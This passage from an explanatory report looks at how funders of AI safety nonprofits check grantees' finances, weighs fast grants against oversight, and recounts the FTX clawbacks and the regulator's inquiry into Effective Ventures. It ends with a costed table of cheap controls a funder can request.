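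Coefficient Giving asks more of foreign charities, including a sanctions check on their leaders and sometimes financial reports. But the person deciding on the next grant may not read the reports that are collected. Some of Coefficient's grants go through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sometimes requires annual reports to meet its own legal obligations. Coefficient tells grantees that it typically doesn't see these reports and encourages spending minimal time on them.

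The Survival and Flourishing Fund typically pays charities within about 20 business days, although due diligence by its donor-advised fund can add one to three months. It runs background checks before making grants to for-profit companies. It also offers to match money that a group raises from other donors, after checking copies of the receipts the group sent them. According to the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a group can exclude its main funder from the match, so the match rewards the group for finding new donors.

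A grant agreement can also give the funder the right to inspect the grantee's books. Coefficient's guidance doesn't mention such a right, but individual agreements may include one. Program officers may learn more about a group's finances in conversation than the written rules suggest. But a call about research progress is unlikely to expose a fictitious contractor, especially if the funder speaks only to the director.

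### The case for fast grants

Some funders deliberately ask for even less. According to Manifund, applying for a BlueDot Impact Rapid Grant, worth up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which tries to fill urgent gaps, has about one full-time employee and may give $40 million in 2026. At SFF, around 40 individuals can each approve grants from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

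Supporters of this approach think the field is short of organizations as well as money. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, designed its new AI fund to be fast and "tolerant of failure". It is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that too few groups will be able to use it. On this view, a month's delay for paperwork could do more harm than an occasional bad grant, particularly if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away.

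Fast funders can hold people accountable in other ways. Manifund makes its grants public, so anyone can question them. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) raises or lowers each grantmaker's budget based on how well their past grants turned out. This gives grantmakers a reason to choose good projects, but a project can turn out well even if someone steals from it.

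The argument for speed is strongest for small grants. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,181 Rapid Grants totaling about $3.5 million, or roughly $3,000 each. Spending $300 to vet each one would have used 10% of the money, compared with 0.04% of a $700,000 grant. Many small grants also go to individuals, who have no colleagues who could steal the money.

For larger grants, how quickly a funder approves the grant matters less than what it checks afterwards, because even a six-month investigation can't find a theft that hasn't happened yet. A funder could approve a grant in a week and still ask six months later who reads the bank statements. It can also tolerate failure and ask for receipts, because a project that honestly failed can still show what it bought.

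Fast decisions by one person make favoritism easier, especially where grantmakers and grantees are often friends. SFF bars its recommenders from funding groups with which they have a conflict of interest. Lightcone estimated that about half of the recommenders had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone's funding, partly because of friendships. The rule protects SFF's money, but it also excludes some of the people who know the group best.

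### Can audits replace reputation?

Donors who know little about a charity's finances have to rely partly on its reputation, and audits seem to reduce that reliance. Duguay (2022) found that where state audit rules apply, donations are less concentrated on the largest and best-known charities, and a higher share of taxpayers donates.

In the study, total donations rose noticeably only for charities whose work outsiders find especially hard to judge. AI safety research probably fits that description, so an audit might help a little-known group attract money from, say, an Anthropic employee who has never met its director. An audit would probably matter less to Coefficient, which interviews its grantees. The study covers the whole charitable sector and reports associations, so it can't show what an audit would do for a particular research group.

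Charities also rely on reputation when they decide whose money to accept. In 2022, that went badly wrong.

### FTX: when the donor commits the fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave heavily to causes that included AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX had paid for some of its giving with money it owed to customers, so its grantees faced claims for money that many had already spent. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes recover its past gifts for its creditors, even from recipients who did nothing wrong.

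FTX and its affiliates had made over 1,200 charitable donations. Their lawyers pursued the largest first and collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, but many people with grants under $50,000 had still received letters demanding the money back.

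The general deadline for the FTX estate to bring claims against grantees passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains. The expired deadline doesn't protect grantees whom the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend it, and a commenter warned that other countries may allow more time.

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, paid back $26.8 million, an amount equal to everything the two had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates*. The British charity paid about $4.2 million of it. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud at FTX. Effective Ventures then tightened its checks on donors and decided to turn its projects into independent organizations.

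Many smaller groups had received FTX money through Effective Ventures. According to a commenter on *habryka's Quick takes*, a forum thread, the settlement papers for Effective Ventures' American charity described suing these groups as uneconomical. BERI, a nonprofit that supports academic research on existential risk, returned all of its FTX funds.

The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed. They set aside the FTX money the charity still held, about £3.3 million and $300,000, and reported the problem to the Commission within eight days of the bankruptcy.

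The inquiry also found some of the weak governance that Fodor had criticized in effective altruism. Two trustees had ties to FTX, one as chief executive of its foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking fund. It wasn't always clear which organization they were acting for. Until October 2022, new trustees didn't have to disclose conflicts of interest. The charity hadn't regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew, and staff hadn't consistently followed them. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Charity Commission found no evidence that any conflict had gone unmanaged or that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

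Better staff controls at the grantees would not have prevented the FTX losses. Requiring a second person to approve payments protects money leaving a charity, but the fraud happened before the money arrived. A grantee that reconciled its bank account would have found a real deposit from the expected donor, and an audit of the grantee would have confirmed the grant. Checks on the donor might have helped, but a charity rarely gets to examine a donor's accounts.

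Good records and reserves could still limit the damage. A group that tracks each grant separately knows how much of a donor's money it still has and can set it aside, as Effective Ventures did. A group that has already spent the money is much worse off. Lightcone returned about half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% of it on legal fees. Tallinn and an organization linked to SFF advanced $1.7 million for the settlement, largely in exchange for smaller future donations from Tallinn.

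The five-person nonprofit might not survive a similar claim. If its main funder collapsed after giving it $700,000, and its repayment and legal fees were in the same proportions as Lightcone's, it would owe $350,000 and pay $105,000 in legal fees. The total of $455,000 is more than its $400,000 in assets and over six times the median theft from a nonprofit. It would also have lost 70% of its income.

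### What can a funder ask for at little cost?

A large funder can get most of the benefit of oversight for a small percentage of the grant. The costs in the table are guesses for a $700,000 annual grant to a five-person group.

| Request | Cost to the funder | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Read the group's answer about diversions on Form 990 | Five minutes | Reveals thefts the group has already disclosed |
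| Ask the board treasurer who can move money and who reads the bank statement | Ten minutes, twice a year | Shows whether one person controls everything |
| Pay quarterly | Three extra transfers | Puts only $175,000 at risk at a time and exposes cash shortages sooner |
| Pay for an outside bookkeeper | $12,000 a year | Separates keeping the books from paying the bills |
| Pay an accountant to check the year's payees | $5,000 a year | Could expose fictitious contractors and payments to relatives |

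The two paid items cost $17,000, or 2.4% of the grant. The funder can count them as direct costs, so they don't use up the 15% that Coefficient usually allows for indirect costs such as rent. If several funders support the group, they can split the bill and agree which of them will read the accountant's report.

Checks would also cost little for a funder with many grantees. Coefficient listed 232 grants in the two programs that Manifund counts as its 2025 AI safety giving. Checking every grant at $5,000 each would have cost about $1.2 million, or 0.3% of the amount granted. Spending $5,000 to check a $12,000 grant would make no sense, so a funder might require checks only for grants above, say, $250,000.

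A funder can also make it less risky for a board to admit a theft. The grant agreement could require the board to report any suspected theft within ten days, and promise that a prompt report won't by itself end the grant. While the board investigates, the funder could pay one month at a time instead of stopping payment. For the five-person group, that would put about $58,000 of the funder's money at risk at a time, and the group could keep paying its researchers without using up its reserves. A board that hid the theft would lose this protection.
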